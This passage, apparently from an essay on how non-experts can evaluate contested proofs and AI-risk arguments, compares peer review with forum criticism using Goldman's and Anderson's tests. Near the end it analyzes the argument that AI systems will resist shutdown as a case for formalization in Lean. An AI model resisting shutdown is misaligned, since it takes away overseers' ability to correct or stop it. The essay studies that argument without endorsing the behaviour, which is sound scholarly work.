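| Readers who find nothing wrong | Probability the argument is sound, if readers can see every error | Probability if 30% of errors are invisible to them |
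|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 57% |
| 12 | 94% | 74% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 77% |

Adding more readers of the same kind can never raise the probability of catching a fatal error above 77%. But a thirteenth reader from outside the group, with a 20% chance of spotting any fatal error, would raise it from 74% to 78%.

The calculation does not show that forums or journals are better in general. A single referee who would catch 93% of fatal errors provides as much evidence as twelve ordinary readers who are capable of finding any such error. If ten of the twelve only follow the other two, the probability that the proof is sound falls back to 61%. Even odds are also a high starting estimate for a claimed solution to a famous problem. If only one such proof in a hundred is sound, the probability rises to about 13% when twelve readers find no fatal error.

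### Experts who can restate the argument

If independence matters this much, whether an argument appears on a forum or in a journal may matter less than whether uncommitted experts can restate and check it. Woit took roughly this view of the publication of Mochizuki's proof.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains why committed followers add so little evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs, even if the guru is usually right. More generally, a second expert's agreement with the first is extra evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If the second expert would agree 80% of the time either way, their agreement adds no evidence. If they would agree with a true claim 80% of the time but with a false one only 40% of the time, their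 agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true.

Goldman also counts a second expert who hears the first expert's reasons, thinks of objections the first had not considered, and finds that they fail. The three teams that wrote out Perelman's proof in detail did something close to this. Project LANA tried to do the same for Mochizuki's proof and reached an equation it could not prove. Outsiders learned more from each of these results than they would have from another vote for or against the proof.

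This kind of check works best when the claim is precise. If it is vague, critics who restate the argument can be told that they have described a different one, as happened to Scholze and Stix and to the forum reviewers who misread Kokotajlo. Checking an argument also takes a lot of time, and experts with no commitment to a conclusion have little reason to spend it. Those who study an argument and accept it may then join the people working on it, so it is fairer to ask what they had at stake before they read it.

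In *An Opportunity for Reforming Peer Review*, Copeland and Marin (2024) propose an "open forum" model of refereeing for philosophy. They see critical engagement as a skill that people develop by practising it on one another's ideas. If they are right, a field that lacks skilled readers can train them, but the training will take time.

### When a forum resembles the readers of 2010

The most useful sign of careful checking is that readers reject a bad argument even when they accept its conclusion. Nearly everyone who criticised Deolalikar's paper believed its conclusion, that P ≠ NP. On a forum about AI risk, criticism of an alarming forecast means more when it comes from people who are themselves alarmed.

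The critics in 2010 also came from several fields. Even a large group of logicians might have missed the flaw outside the logic.

Votes are a weaker sign, because they depend on who is voting. Bentham's Bulldog's post against functional decision theory did much worse on LessWrong, where the theory has many supporters, than on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone who cannot judge the post cannot tell from the scores whether LessWrong readers disliked the conclusion or knew the subject better and saw more mistakes.

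The author's response to a good objection is more informative. Lifland paid titotal for finding errors and dropped an argument that titotal had refuted. A forum starts to resemble a circle of supporters when its members mainly tell critics that they have not studied enough, as Mochizuki told the experts outside his group.

The same forum can check one post well and another badly. A commenter on *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* admitted to contributing clever ideas partly for status, and found it very discouraging to post something and get no response. If others feel the same way, they will comment where there is already an audience, so a famous forecast will attract critics while a technical post with an equally serious error gets none.

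### Goldman's and Anderson's tests

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts: the arguments each gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. A novice who cannot judge an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered.

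In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) sets out tests for judging scientific testimony, designed for anyone with a high-school education and access to the web. She asks whether the scientists giving it have the right expertise, are honest, and answer to other researchers. Avoiding peer review counts against them, and so does repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. The last step is to look for a consensus of trustworthy experts. She advises laypeople to suspend judgment until there is one.

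Both proofs are useful trials of these tests.

| Test | Deolalikar's proof | Mochizuki's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to objections | He promised answers but never showed that his logic covered all of P | He replied at length, but most experts still cannot see why the disputed step follows |
| Independent agreement | Specialists in different fields found different flaws | Several readers got stuck at the same step, and few people outside Mochizuki's circle vouched for the proof |
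| Expertise and track record | Stronger among the critics | Strong on both sides |
| Interests | The critics had little to gain | Colleagues at his institute decided to publish |
| Peer review | He reportedly submitted a revised version, with no known result | He passed it, and the Scholze–Stix report never went through it |
| Expert consensus | The proof fails | Most experts regard abc as open |

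By the end of the first week, a layperson could have used the tests to reach the right verdict on Deolalikar. Mochizuki's case is harder because a journal had refereed his papers but not the objection to them, so anyone who relied on peer review would have sided with him. They would have needed to know about the journal's conflict of interest to give its decision less weight.

Anderson's test for unanswered refutations does not settle that case either. She imagines an evolution denier who says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossil ancestors of whales, and the denier repeats the claim. Anyone can see that this is not an answer. But if the denier replied that two of the fossils were reptiles, the reply would have the form of an answer, and only someone who knew the fossils could tell that it was false. Mochizuki's reply to Scholze and Stix also has the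 form of an answer. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether novices can reliably reach a better justified judgment by such methods.

Suspending judgment gives the right result for abc, because mathematicians treat an unsettled conjecture as unproved. Readers of an argument about AI risk have no such default. While a government waits for a consensus, it still has to decide what developers may build, and its decision will favour one side.

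Several of the other tests are also harder to apply to AI risk. No single field covers the subject, so a machine-learning researcher or a philosopher may be an expert on one premise and a novice on the next. People on both sides also have financial interests, since AI companies want to sell their products and safety organisations need donors who worry about AI. Such interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

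Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Ordinary people cannot calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Forecasts about AI capabilities can be tested the same way. A prediction that humanity will permanently lose control of AI cannot be tested in time to help anyone choose an expert, though an expert's record on smaller predictions might help.

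### Where mathematics is the wrong model

The comparison with mathematics may be misleading. A commenter on the Alignment Journal's announcement wrote that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and lack both foundational concepts and data, and thought very speculative philosophy would be especially hard for reviewers to judge. The journal still plans to lean towards conceptual and theoretical work at first.

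When people don't agree on standards, they also object to sound arguments. In the calculation with twelve readers, suppose each reader also sees a "fatal error" in 15% of sound arguments. An argument that survives all twelve is then 67% likely to be sound instead of 94%, and a single objection raises the probability of a real fatal error only from 50% to 57%. In mathematics, other specialists can usually confirm a fatal error, and a single confirmed objection is enough to reject the proof.

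A proof with one missing step proves nothing, but an argument for danger can have several doubtful premises and still justify precautions. Even Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% might be high enough to act on.

The evidence for such premises can also change. A valid proof stays valid, but a claim about how developers train AI systems can become true or false within a few years. Reviewers may have been right to find a premise implausible when they read it, but readers who rely on that review later may be wrong.

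These differences are greatest for premises and definitions, while checking inferences is closer to checking mathematics. Thornley and titotal could look for faults in the coherence argument and the *AI 2027* model without first settling how dangerous AI is. In the dispute over FDT, by contrast, people disagreed about the standards themselves.

### Whether AI risk arguments can be formalized

People can formalize parts of an argument about AI risk, and the attempt can expose a missing premise. For example, the argument that AI systems will resist shutdown has a gap if one premise is about lasting goals and another is only about completing tasks. In Lean, "pursues a lasting goal" and "is good at completing tasks" would be separate properties, and the proof would not compile until the author added a premise connecting them, such as a claim that training systems to complete tasks also gives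 some of them lasting goals. Much of the disagreement is about that premise. Lean could then confirm that the conclusion follows, but people would need evidence about real systems to decide whether the added premise is true.

Turner and colleagues made progress of this kind with their theorem, because critics no longer had to guess what "most goals" meant. But the dispute then became about whether real AI systems resemble the agents in the theorem.

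An author can also strongly influence the result by choosing the definitions. Alpöge used Mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but AI risk researchers have no library of agreed definitions for words like "goal" or "power". An author who writes both the definitions and the proof can make the conclusion follow by defining "power" so broadly that any system that stays switched on has some.
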